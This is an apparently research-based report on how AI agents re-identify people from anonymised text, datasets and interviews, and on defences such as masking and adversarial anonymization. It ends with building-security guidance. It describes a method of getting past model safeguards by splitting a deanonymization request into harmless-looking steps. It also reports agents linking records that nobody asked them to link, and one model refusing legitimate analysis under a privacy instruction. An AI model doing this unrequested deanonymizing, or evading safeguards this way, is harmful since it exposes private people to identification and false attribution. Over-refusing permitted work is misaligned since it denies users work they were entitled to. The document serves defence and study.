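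That estimate is fragile because the test contained only 5,000 targets with no match. At those odds, 90 per cent precision allows a wrong name for roughly one in a million such targets. The attack must have made no such mistake at its strictest setting, because a single one would have cut the estimated precision to about 4 per cent. The result is good evidence that the models abstain when a target has no match, but 5,000 cases are too few to establish an error rate of one in a million.

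### Agents on the open web

The four-stage attack needs a prepared pool of candidates, but the agents that Lermen and colleagues sent onto the open web had to find candidates themselves. Of 338 Hacker News users, again people who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, the agents correctly identified 226, misidentified 25 and abstained on the rest, giving 67 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

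Two smaller groups from Reddit were harder to identify. Among 25 academics whose usernames revealed their real names, the agents identified 13 but got five wrong. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address to get advice on their CVs, they identified nine, or 25 per cent, and got one wrong. Many in the second group stayed anonymous because, once direct identifiers were removed, their posts discussed only software engineering in general and didn't mention an employer or a project.

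Everyone in these tests had at some point published the link that the researchers then removed. This lets the researchers check each guess, but it also makes the tests easier. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address in a biography has no reason to be careful in the comments, and may well discuss colleagues, conferences and the local café. Lermen and colleagues kept such details and deleted only what would lead straight to the person in a web search. They accept that recall will be lower for people who are trying to hide, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, because a cautious attacker has no reason to guess more wildly about them. That is plausible for each guess, but, as the formula shows, precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found.

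The models may also have recognised text from their training data, which probably included Hacker News and Reddit. Lermen and colleagues suspect the data did not include LinkedIn profiles, and point out that more reasoning effort improved the results, which memory alone would not explain.

Researchers have also used language models to try to identify people who had not revealed who they were. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 125 interviews with scientists about how they used AI in their research, with some details redacted. In January 2026 Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* showed that agents with web search could match project descriptions in the interviews to published papers. Li recovered six identities from 24 interviews. Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 interviews in which scientists talked about past research. Their agents named 11 people, and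 nine of the names seemed right when the researchers checked by hand. The interviewees have not confirmed any of these names, so the figures are estimates. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify this way, because their job requires them to publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names.

### Netflix and AOL again

The two famous releases of 2006 also help show what has changed, because people had already attacked them by older means. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave both to AI agents.

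For Netflix, they drew 1,000 subscribers at random from the release and made a noisy note of two, four, six or eight ratings for each, as if a colleague had remembered a few films. On average, half of the ratings were off by one star, and the dates could be wrong by up to three weeks. The agent had plain instructions to compare films, stars and dates. It could write and run code but had no web access. The older algorithm worked from the same notes.

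| Ratings in the note | Older algorithm | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With eight ratings, the language models had almost no room to improve on the algorithm. With two, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 79.2 per cent of subscribers, against 56.0 per cent for the algorithm, because it made better use of weak clues such as how close the dates were. Letting the algorithm tolerate date errors of 21 days instead of 14, which suits the noise better, raises its rate to 60.2 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the algorithm, and its results varied widely between the three samples. It often left several candidates unresolved when so few films overlapped. The success rate does not penalise wrong answers, so it gives no credit for leaving a case unresolved, and an attacker who cares about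 precision might prefer Claude 4.5.

On tidy data, both agents beat a good algorithm by a few points when given four ratings. With two ratings, only GPT-5 beat it by a wide margin. The larger change is in the work required. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to devise weights, tolerances and a rule for abstaining. Ko and colleagues gave the agents a short description of the task instead.

No algorithm had identified anyone in the AOL logs, because there was no table to match them against. Ko and colleagues first excluded people who had searched for their own name or pasted in a CV. They then picked 40 search histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, and gave them to an agent that ran on Google's Gemini and could search the web. The agent proposed ten identities that the researchers could corroborate by hand from public records. In one case,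 searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and certain kinds of venue each fitted many people, but together fitted only one person in the public record.

Ko and colleagues chose the 40 AOL users for their repeated clues, so the agent's success with ten of them can't be generalized to the average user. Ten is still more people than reporters and bloggers publicly named when the logs came out, and the agent was working twenty years later, when much of the web of 2006 had gone. Once a search history has a name attached, its searches about illness, debt or a lawsuit can be linked to that person.

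The agent was less successful at identifying people from ordinary chat logs. From 1,916 ChatGPT conversations, Ko and colleagues selected 30 that touched on private matters, masked the names, e-mail addresses and file paths, and let the agent combine clues across the conversations. It identified one person, correctly, from a research group with at most twelve possible users. Most conversations led only to a broad group of people.

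### Links that nobody asked for

In the examples so far, the attacker was trying to identify someone. Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents would identify people while doing another task. Their benchmark, InferLink, uses invented data. Each case has two tables of ten records, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. For example, one table might hold customers' purchases and the other anonymous product reviews, with a few columns in common. The same tables are used with three different requests. In the first, the user asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In the second, the user asks for anyone who appears in both tables, and in the third, for one particular customer.

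| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find one particular customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| Ordinary analysis, with an instruction to protect privacy | 5% | 0% | 7% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the agent identified the overlapping person. There are a hundred ways to pair the records, so lucky guesses explain very little of the agent's success.

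The analysis seldom depended on linking records to a person, even though Ko and colleagues kept only scenarios that required both tables. The obvious way to find out whether reviewers spend more is to match reviewers with buyers, but GPT-5 completed most of the tasks and identified the person in only 13 per cent of them. An instruction to protect privacy nearly eliminated the linking, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the analysis itself, from 0.97 to 0.92 for Claude 4.5 and from 0.87 to 0.77 for GPT-5.

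The experiment's tables had ten records each and one clean overlap, so they were far simpler than real data, in which several people may look almost identical. Still, the experiment shows that an assistant with both tables open may recover a withheld link and tell an analyst who wrote a review, even if the analyst had no interest in knowing.

### Against private investigators

Lermen and colleagues wrote that their agents did in minutes what could take a person hours, but they did not time any people. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues made a direct comparison in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (December 2026). Their agent starts from a person's name, with enough detail to rule out namesakes, and writes a dossier from sources that anyone can query online. This reverses the earlier task, because the identity is known and the agent looks for what the person has kept separate from it.

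Antipov (2026) describes the comparison in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab. Seven volunteers agreed to intrusive questions about their family, relationships and whereabouts, 88 in total. Three professional investigators, who charged $72 an hour on average, could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. In about four hours they answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average of $70 to spend, it answered 78 per cent correctly. It also found 15 answers that none of the investigators did.

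The agent wrote dossiers averaging 12,800 words on about 140 volunteers, for around $100 each. Eighty-nine volunteers read their dossiers in full and rated them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce the same thing. That would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' average rate, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publisher. Just over a quarter thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them.

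The agent found some things that the volunteers believed they had hidden. It established that two of one man's relationships had overlapped, connected other people to anonymous accounts they had used for years, and occasionally found home addresses. 爱范儿 quotes a volunteer who was sure that the address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have deduced it. Some of the agent's methods went beyond web search. It guessed the addresses of subdomains, which are separate sections of a website. It also inferred time zones from something few people would think of as a disclosure, the timestamps that programmers leave when they save changes to shared code.

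The dossiers also contained mistakes, and nearly 97 per cent of the volunteers found at least one. Antipov reports that in a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3 per cent of the statements were false and another 2 per cent were impossible to settle. The 3 per cent rate is consistent with nearly every volunteer finding a mistake, because a dossier with 300 statements would contain about nine false ones. One dossier listed the family cat, which had a Facebook page, as the volunteer's sister. Another wrongly suggested that a volunteer had exaggerated professional achievements, an accusation the volunteer said could end a career. Readers who have just confirmed many true statements are likely to believe a false one as well.

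Paleka and colleagues also tried planting false information about one volunteer. They thanked a fictitious girlfriend in the acknowledgements of a paper, changed a birth year and a home town on social media, and altered the dates of an internship. The resulting dossier included a note that the person seemed to be engaged in deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the fictitious girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent spend 5 per cent more of its budget. A single volunteer is too few to show that decoys never work, but the result suggests that confusing an aggregator is difficult because inconsistencies between sources are themselves a clue.

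### Cheaper, or better?

Lermen and colleagues hold that language models have changed only the cost of an investigation. Another possibility is that models also find connections that people miss. If Lermen and colleagues are right, a publisher can still trust a competent person to review the fragments, given enough time. But if models find more than people do, even a thorough human review will miss some links.

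The best evidence for the second reading is the 15 answers that the investigators failed to find. But the investigators had about four hours, could not interview anyone or visit any place, and lacked some of the online sources they would normally use. The volunteers thought the dossiers represented 30 hours of work. The investigators might have found those answers too in 30 hours, but nobody has tested this. About one volunteer in eight doubted that a specialist could have compiled such a detailed dossier, but volunteers are not experts in how investigators work. GPT-5 outperformed an algorithm on the sparse Netflix notes, which tells us little about how it compares with people.

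The methods also suggest that the change is mainly one of cost. Many programmers would know how to deduce a time zone from timestamps, and security testers routinely guess subdomains. It is unusual to have the knowledge of a programmer, a genealogist and a local newspaper reader available at once, for every target, for a few dollars, but a client could get the same by hiring several specialists at greater expense.

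For bulk work, though, the distinction matters little. Matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against 89,000 accounts involves nearly 88 million possible pairs. At a minute each, one person working nonstop would need about 167 years. An investigator would take shortcuts, but nobody has ever hired investigators to find the accounts of a thousand unremarkable programmers. The full pipeline found nearly half of those accounts. The models in these experiments dated from 2025 or so, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

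The fall in cost matters most for targets that nobody used to think worth investigating. A rival would have paid almost $5,700 to investigate all twenty of the engineering firm's drawings at the investigators' price of $284 each, but would pay between $20 and $80 at the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid. However, those prices are for finding people, who leave behind comments, CVs and search histories, and a cooling plant leaves few such traces.

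## Does removing names and details from text stop these models?

People who publish an interview, a chat log or a case report usually remove some details first. The standard method is entity masking, in which software finds and blanks out names, places, organisations and similar items. Researchers who release large text collections often use Presidio, a free masking tool from Microsoft. The engineering firm did much the same by hand when it deleted the title block from its drawing.

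*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argued that masking can remove specified items but can't be said to preserve privacy, because whether a detail is private depends on its context. It is hard to measure how much protection masking does give. Researchers who attack interviews with anonymous people, as Lermen and colleagues and Ko and colleagues did, have no list of correct answers, so they can't easily tell a plausible wrong name from the right one.

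### Invented interviews, real people

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, avoided this problem by creating interviews to which they already knew the answers. They started with r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are and take questions from strangers, and kept 822 people whose posts linked to a working web page. One model extracted facts about each person from those pages, such as jobs, employers and projects. Another wrote an interview in which the person talks about using AI at work, following eight questions modelled on Anthropic's real interviews. They told it to describe employers and publications without naming them, and human reviewers removed identifiers that remained. About half of the extracted facts reached the interviews, 31 per cent stated outright and 22 per cent hinted at. Thirty people who tried to tell the invented interviews from real ones were right 49.3 per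 cent of the time, no better than chance.

Wen and Li then told AI agents to identify each speaker. They tested fifteen configurations (models with particular settings) from OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers. Most could make up to ten web searches per interview, with r/IAmA filtered out of the results. The five best configurations identified between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of the 822 speakers. Two of the five were open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

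Wen and Li compared defences on a sample of 143 interviews, using twelve of the configurations. They sampled only interviews that at least one of the twelve had already identified, so the rates below are much higher than they would be for interviews in general. The learned passages in the table are those that a small model had learned to recognise as risky.

| Defence | Share of text changed | Identified, average of 12 attackers | Identified by the most successful attacker |
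|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Entity masking | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Paraphrasing learned passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Deleting learned passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Swapping in false details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Telling the attacker to respect privacy | 0% | 21.6% | 58.0% |

Every defence lowered the average, but part of the drop may be due to chance. Wen and Li found in other tests that the same agent can suggest different people when run twice on the same text. If the 75.1 per cent comes from the runs they used to choose the sample, a second run without any defence would probably have scored lower too.

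### Why masking removes so little

Direct identifiers had already been removed from the interviews, so they contained hardly any names and masking changed less than half a per cent of the text. The 75.1 per cent for the undefended interviews therefore measures what attackers can do without names.

A speaker in an invented interview says that she played the bassoon professionally, retrained as a vet and spent three years setting up a floating animal clinic. Masking tools look for fixed categories of item, and her sentence names no person, place or organisation. But few vets were once bassoonists, and very few of those have started a floating clinic. An agent can type the whole description into a search engine and find a local newspaper's article about her. In Wen and Li's interviews, too, the identifying information was typically a role described alongside a project and a time span.

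Wen and Li report that at least one of the twelve attackers still succeeded on 85.3 per cent of the masked interviews. Moonshot's Kimi K3 alone had the same score, so either the other eleven succeeded on no interview that Kimi K3 missed, or the figure covers only the strongest attacker and the true share would be higher.

Masking also becomes less effective as models improve. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, identified 26.6 per cent of the masked interviews when it could search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79.0 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. A publisher who had tested masked text against the older model would have felt fairly safe releasing it, and could not have withdrawn it a year later.

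### Tools that miss what they look for

Masking tools also miss some of the items they are designed to catch. For *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) built 100 profiles from American census records. Each had five traits, such as date of birth, occupation and state, that together would almost certainly identify one person. Each also had one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number or an address. GPT-4.1 wrote each profile into three versions of a medical appointment, a meeting or a chatbot conversation. One version stated the details plainly, another stated them in an unusual form, such as slang or odd formatting, and the third only implied them.

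After each tool cleaned the text, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details. Krčo and colleagues counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered their direct identifier, or enough of their traits that probably fewer than five Americans would share them. The table gives the share of people re-identified.

| Tool | Details stated plainly | Stated in an unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
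| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Microsoft's commercial service, Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a masking prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all tools tested | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure had the best results for stated details, partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. The language model was more precise but cost more to run. Presidio left 48 per cent of people identifiable in a set of English texts, but 88 per cent in the Spanish version and 86 per cent in the Chinese version.

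When the text only implied the details, the tools made almost no difference. Unprotected text of this kind exposed only 32 per cent of people, but that is weak evidence that hinting is safe, because this attacker could not search the web and worked through a list of standard traits. The floating clinic is not a standard trait, and an agent with a search engine would have searched for it immediately.

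### Deleting, rewording and lying

Wen and Li's more successful edits targeted the passages that attackers had used. They gave a model the interviews along with the attackers' search queries, results and some of their reasoning, and asked it to mark the passages that had revealed the speaker's identity. They then trained a much smaller model to find such passages in new interviews without seeing any attack. Deleting what it marked lowered the average identification rate to 35.1 per cent.

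The method looks far better than masking, but it also deleted six times as much text. Wen and Li did not report the effect of deleting the same amount at random, so some of the gain may come simply from deleting more text. The small model seems to have learned something about which text is risky, since 77 per cent of the text it marked overlapped with the larger model's choices, up from 20 per cent before training.

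Paraphrasing the same passages worked less well than deleting them, with a rate of 48.4 per cent. New wording stops an attacker from matching exact phrases, but "a clinic for animals on a boat" is as good a search query as "a floating veterinary clinic". Paraphrasing keeps the identifying fact, which can be hidden only by removing or changing it.

Wen and Li gave a model the list of true facts about each speaker and had it replace any that appeared in the interview with plausible false ones of the same type. This changed less than one per cent of the text and more than halved the attackers' average success rate, to 34.2 per cent. At least one of the twelve attackers still succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews (69 per cent).

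The remaining successes had two main causes. A fact can appear in several places, and if the edit misses one, an attacker can still search for it. Some of the stronger models also detected contradictions between details, attributed them to transcription errors, and kept the candidate that the rest of the text supported. If the editor turns the bassoonist into a cellist and the three years into five, the floating clinic still leads to the right vet, and an attacker who has found her will readily attribute the wrong instrument to a transcription error. The Netflix attack similarly tolerated mistakes.

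False details also make a document untrue, which matters if anyone wants to study or rely on it. Other anonymization methods forbid inventing details for this reason. The instructions in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) allow an anonymizer to change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I". The vaguer wording stays true, though it still narrows down a little who the writer could be.

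### One model attacks while another rewrites

Careful generalizing of this kind needs an editor who knows which details are risky. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used a language model's skill at inference to find them. In their method, usually called adversarial anonymization, one model reads the text and tries to infer personal attributes such as age, sex, location and income. A second model reads those inferences and rewrites whatever led to them. The first model then attacks the new version, and the cycle continues until it can infer nothing or a set number of rounds has passed. In symbols, if *t* is the text after round *i*, then

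*A*ᵢ = attack(*t*ᵢ) and *t*ᵢ₊₁ = rewrite(*t*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ)

where *A* is the set of inferences. Their example is a comment from someone who walked over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. It names no place, so a masking tool leaves it alone. But the left shark was a dancer in the half-time show of the 2015 Super Bowl, which took place in Glendale, Arizona, and a model knows that. The attacker would report Glendale as an inference, and the rewriter would make the event vaguer.

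Staab and colleagues tested this on comments by 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7 per cent of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3 per cent after Azure had masked the text. That fell to 41.6 per cent after five rounds of adversarial anonymization, in which a model rewrites the text using feedback from an attacker that tries to infer the attributes. Without that feedback, the same rewriter did about ten percentage points worse. Precise facts were easier to hide than broad ones, and after three rounds GPT-4 could still infer 46.1 per cent of people's countries but only 1.3 per cent of their cities. Fifty participants rated the rewritten text as more readable than Azure's, with average scores of 0.89 and 0.38 out of 1.

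The publisher has to run a capable model on the unedited text, which may mean sending it to an outside company. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, therefore trained a small model, which a publisher could run on its own computers, to do both the guessing and the rewriting. On invented comments, GPT-4 inferred 62.5 per cent of attributes from the originals, 43.4 per cent after one round with OpenAI's larger GPT-4o as the anonymizer, and 39.1 per cent after one round with the small model. Two more rounds with the small model lowered this to 26.3 per cent, but the text lost much of its meaning. "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" became a remark about figuring things out like puzzles, which hides that the writer is a programmer but spoils the joke. On harder texts, where the clues lay in the context, GPT-4 still inferred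 50.5 per cent after three rounds. Small models without this training may do worse, and *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that adversarial anonymization with such models can ruin a text.

Krčo and colleagues found that adversarial anonymization depends on a list of attributes to hide, a weakness that matters more to a publisher. With the exact list for their benchmark, it left only 2 per cent of people identifiable when the text had stated the details plainly, better than any other tool they tried. With a random five of the fifteen attributes, it left 44 per cent identifiable, no better than the average tool. A publisher releasing an interview with a vet, for example, has no reason to put "floating clinic" on such a list.

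In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), Li, Wen and Li tried to fill this gap. Their system, AURA, uses a web-searching agent to find the details in each interview that could lead to the speaker. It adds these to the usual list of identifying details, blanks out the risky passages, writes several replacements and picks the one that best hides the speaker. Li and colleagues tested it on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, all of which an agent had previously traced to a person or a small group of people. They then used three models with web search to try to identify the speakers again. They also took 4,758 useful pairings of a fact about a speaker's background with something that speaker said, and checked how many a reader could still recover.

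| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| A single, simple request to a model to anonymize the text | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with clues specific to each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0 to 76.1% |
| Random word changes, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Random word changes, weakest setting | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

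Each range runs from the result of the least successful of the three attackers to that of the most successful. The random word changes are a form of differential privacy, and at the strongest setting they left no useful text.

AURA did well mainly because of its longer list of attributes. When Li and colleagues limited it to the older method's eight attributes and underlying model, attackers identified about as many interviews as they did after adversarial anonymization, an average of just under 11 out of 53. The vague, simple request also protected people better than a detailed prompt that told the model what to change and what to preserve. Attackers identified between 23 and 33 interviews after the detailed prompt, presumably because the model obeyed the instruction to preserve things.

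AURA's results are the best for any defence that keeps the text readable, but they come from only 53 interviews, and nobody has confirmed who the speakers are. Two of AURA's three researchers also wrote AgentDoxx, so replication by another group would strengthen the evidence considerably. AURA offers no guarantee against an attacker who searches differently from the agent that drew up the list.

### What the model remembers and what it looks up

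An agent can identify a speaker from web pages it finds or from what its model learned in training. Lermen and colleagues said that their use of commercial web search made it hard to separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's. Wen and Li addressed this by running four models with and without search.

Without web search, three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the 822 speakers. GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8 per cent. Wen and Li then checked where each name first appeared in the searches. For 22.4 per cent of all the speakers, Kimi K3 identified the person and had typed the name into a query before any page mentioned it, so it must already have guessed the name and used the web to check. It identified another 19.1 per cent after the name first appeared in search results. When Wen and Li repeated the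 test without search, Kimi K3 again identified 81 per cent of the first group but only 25 per cent of the second.

Retrieval is the easier route for a defender to obstruct, because most failed attacks fail there. Even the best configuration retrieved the speaker's name in only 53.3 per cent of interviews, but once the name appeared in the results, the attackers gave the right answer 91.2 per cent of the time. Deleting phrases that would make good search queries therefore helps, as does taking down the page they lead to if the publisher controls it.

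Taking down a page does not remove its contents from a model already trained on it, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Wen and Li estimate that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash would still make roughly half of their successful identifications without retrieval. The publisher can defend against facts learned in training only by changing the text being released.

For most people, the risk of being identified from a model's memory is probably lower than these numbers. Everyone in AgentDoxx had once introduced themselves on Reddit, and Wen and Li could exclude Reddit from the search results but not from the models' training data. A model may have memorised nothing about a vet whose clinic appeared once in a local paper.

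### Asking the attacker to stop

Instructing the models not to identify anyone, or do anything that could help others identify them, lowered the average rate the most, to 21.6 per cent, but compliance varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting never named anyone, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick named somebody in 139 of the 143 interviews, often wrongly.

Refusing to give a name also protects people less than it seems to. In 58 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it still described the person, sometimes with a job, field and institution that would let a reader identify them. In 37 per cent of these cases, the model had found the name while searching. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody in its answers, but it had retrieved the right name in 62 per cent of the interviews, and anyone with access to its search history could have seen it.

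The privacy instruction that Ko and colleagues added to InferLink lowered Claude 4.5's task score far more when the user asked for one particular customer than in ordinary analysis. In those requests, Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 both almost stopped linking the records, but Claude 4.5's score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also refused legitimate comparisons. GPT-5's score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

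A more basic limitation is that the attacker usually controls the instructions. A company can add a privacy rule to the assistant it gives its staff, which should reduce accidental linking, but someone running Kimi K3 on their own machine will leave the rule out. People can also get round a provider's safeguards by never asking for a name. Wen and Li split the task into harmless-looking steps, first asking what kinds of public work a person in the speaker's profession produces, then which details of such work the interview mentions, and finally which published works match. This traced 27 speakers in Anthropic's real interviews, and the direct request had found all but one of them.

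### Who gets found, and who gets blamed

Attackers identified some kinds of people much more often than others. The average configuration identified 51 per cent of the professors in AgentDoxx and 6 per cent of the actors, counting only answers the models gave with high confidence. Professors publish under their own names, as the interviewed scientists did, while actors share their credits with the rest of the cast.

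The models could find nearly half of the people in AgentDoxx because everyone in it had a web page about them. Wen and Li also tried to identify the speakers in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and got 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that held up when they repeated the search. No one knows how many of the other 1,207 speakers a better attack would find. For most people who answer questions about their work, the chance of being identified is probably between those two figures, depending on how much of what they mention is also online.

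The real interviews also produced many unreliable names. When asked directly to identify the speaker, the agent named someone in 72 interviews, but it settled on the same person often enough for Wen and Li to accept the match in only 42 of them. In AgentDoxx, where they could check the answers, the six strongest configurations with search were right about only 18 to 45 per cent of the people they proposed. Keeping only the answers that a model marked as high confidence raised this to between 89 and 97 per cent.

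But the confidence labels are not always reliable. Without search, the share of DeepSeek's most confident answers that were right fell from 99 to 55 per cent. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model did not choose it, 81.6 per cent of the answers named another specific person.

Matching an anonymous text to the wrong person could seriously harm that person. An anonymous interview may contain complaints about an employer or admissions about cutting corners, and a wrong match attributes them to someone who never gave the interview. False details could make this more likely, because an employer invented to protect one speaker may be someone else's real employer. Wen and Li therefore recommend measuring how often a defence leads attackers to the wrong person, as well as how often it prevents a correct match.

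## Can a client, a site and a design be kept apart?

There is less research on buildings than on people but more official guidance, because governments have long worried that terrorists and spies might study the plans. The worry grew when the construction industry adopted building information modelling (BIM), in which architects, engineers and contractors share a detailed digital model with data attached to its parts. ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism advice service, warns that these models probably hold a lot of aggregated information, including the building's design, function and occupants and the exact position of its components. Someone who obtained the engineering firm's complete model of a cold store would have the client, the site and the design in one file.

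### Security rules for building information

In 2015 the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), now the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), sponsored a specification called PAS 1192-5. According to NPSA's *Digital Engineering, Technologies, Projects and Initiatives*, it was meant to help the owners of buildings and infrastructure understand where their information made them vulnerable and which controls they needed. Its successor, the international standard ISO 19650-5, covers sensitive information about any project, asset, product or service throughout its life (ISO, 2020), so it could apply to a drawing of cooling plant as well as to a whole power station.

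The owner first decides whether a project needs special handling, a step called security triage. According to *Understanding ISO 19650-5*, a series in the British trade magazine BIMplus, the top management of the organisation that owns or will own the building is responsible for starting it. If the project does need special handling, the owner draws up a plan. In a later instalment of the series, Piazzi suggests asking who needs access to each piece of information, for how long, and what they should do with it afterwards.

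NPSA's *Building Information Model (BIM) Plain Language Questions* (2015) set out what the client should check at each stage of a project. NPSA mostly requires "need-to-know" access without listing who is excluded, so the last column below lists the people likely to be excluded.

| Stage | What the client should protect | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Strategy | Whether the building or its neighbours are sensitive; anything shared before a contract exists | Bidders and other outsiders |
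| 1. Brief | Details that would otherwise enter planning files; surveys of neighbouring buildings | Planning authorities and, through them, the public |
| 2. Concept design | The project's security classification, its risks and the planned countermeasures | Project staff who don't need to know |
| 3. Developed design | Names and functions of areas; how the building will be used; sensitive performance figures | Project staff who don't need to know |
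| 4. Technical design | Make, model, performance and connections of sensitive equipment; in the most sensitive buildings, emergency and maintenance procedures | Subcontractors working on other parts; outsiders |
| 5. Construction | The site, and the installation of sensitive equipment | People watching the site; other contractors |
| 6. Handover | Information that contractors still hold | Former contractors |
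| 7. Operation | Sensitive items and information when the building changes owner, occupant or use | Outgoing and incoming parties |

Some of the sensitive parts of a design are not obviously about security. NPSA's *Security in mind* gives a building's steel structure as an example. NPSA also stresses that much of a design is harmless, so the skill lies in telling the sensitive parts from the rest. The risk also depends on the occupant. NPSA's *Major infrastructure projects* says that developers who don't yet have a tenant will find it harder to assess the risk, because they can't know who might want to attack the tenant. An office block that is unremarkable with an insurer in it can become a target if a defence ministry moves in. The sensitive fact is then the link between occupant and building, which makes the drawings sensitive too.

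Under NPSA's questions, the client reviews the security documents after each stage of design, construction and handover, in light of the information that stage has produced. The questions contain no formula for aggregation and no threshold above which a set of drawings becomes sensitive. Information about sensitive equipment can go into separate files, so that a contractor who receives the ordinary files does not get everything. The client must also ask at the outset whether neighbouring buildings are sensitive, because a survey of one site may record the site next door. These reviews can catch accumulation inside the project but are less suited to catching association with outside sources, because the project team sees what it has produced and much less of what a regulator, a supplier or a satellite company has published.

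Much of this guidance concerns buildings whose owner and address are public, such as embassies and power stations, so their designers withhold parts of the design. The engineering firm instead publishes the design and withholds the owner and address. In both cases, the protection lasts only until somebody else publishes the withheld information.

### Planning files and other leaks

Planning files are the most likely place for client, site and design to appear together, since an applicant normally has to give a name, an address and drawings. CPNI's *The planning process* describes several ways to keep sensitive material out of public view. The applicant can agree with the planning authority how much detail it needs. If a police counter-terrorism adviser certifies that the security measures are proportionate, the application can generally leave them out. If they have to be included, the authority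 may keep the sensitive part separate from the main register and show it only to people who ask specifically. At a public inquiry, the government can restrict evidence to named people, probably including a special advocate for those who can't see it.

CPNI also tells applicants to leave descriptive labels off sensitive areas such as control rooms. This is decontextualization inside a building, because the plan still shows the room but not its function. A reader with some knowledge of buildings may infer the function from the room's size, position, cooling and cabling, much as the cooling load revealed the type of building in the firm's drawing.

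These procedures depend on local officials knowing about them. In *Sensitive Information in Planning Applications* (2012), the government's chief planner, Steve Quartermain, reminded English authorities that a procedure from 2007 still applied, because some were unsure. The procedures can also attract attention. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles applications for developments by government bodies, has published a direction declaring parts of one application "sensitive" under rules made in 2025. The public can't read those parts but now knows they exist, and Ashby and colleagues include missing data among the things people draw inferences from.

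An ordinary cold store qualifies for little of this protection. Its owner can leave out the details of cameras, barriers and access controls, but the application will still show who wants to build what and where. Other sources add to it, and the engineering firm controls few of them:

| Source | What it often contains | Link it can reveal | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning application | Applicant, address, layout | Client to site, design to site | Client and planning authority |
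| Environmental permit | Operator, address, equipment | Client to site, design to site | Client and regulator |
| Public contract notice | Buyer, winning supplier, description of the work | Firm to client | Buyer, if it is a public body |
| Job advertisement | Employer, town, type of plant | Firm to site | Firm |
| Staff profile | Past projects, dates, places | Design to client | Employee |
| Supplier's announcement | Product, customer | Design to client | Supplier |
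| Photograph | Equipment and surroundings | Design to site | Whoever took it |
| Satellite image | Layout, rooftop equipment | Design to site | Satellite company |

Suppose the drawing belongs to a supermarket chain's new cold store. An engineer who worked on it writes on LinkedIn about cooling "a 40,000-pallet store in the north-west". The company that made the compressors announces an order from the chain. The chain's planning application includes a roof plan with the same arrangement of condensers as the drawing. Even if the firm has kept its promise of confidentiality, a reader can still connect all three pieces. NPSA describes the risk from the client's side, warning that sensitive details often reach the public through planning, consultations and promotional material. Confidentiality agreements can bind a client's contractors, but they don't cover companies that take satellite images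 of the site.

Government policy also adds to the supply of data. According to CPNI's *Security-Minded approach to Open and Shared Data*, British public bodies follow a "presumption to publish" in machine-readable formats unless there is a clear reason not to, such as national security. These formats make records easier to combine, including for someone trying to recover withheld links.

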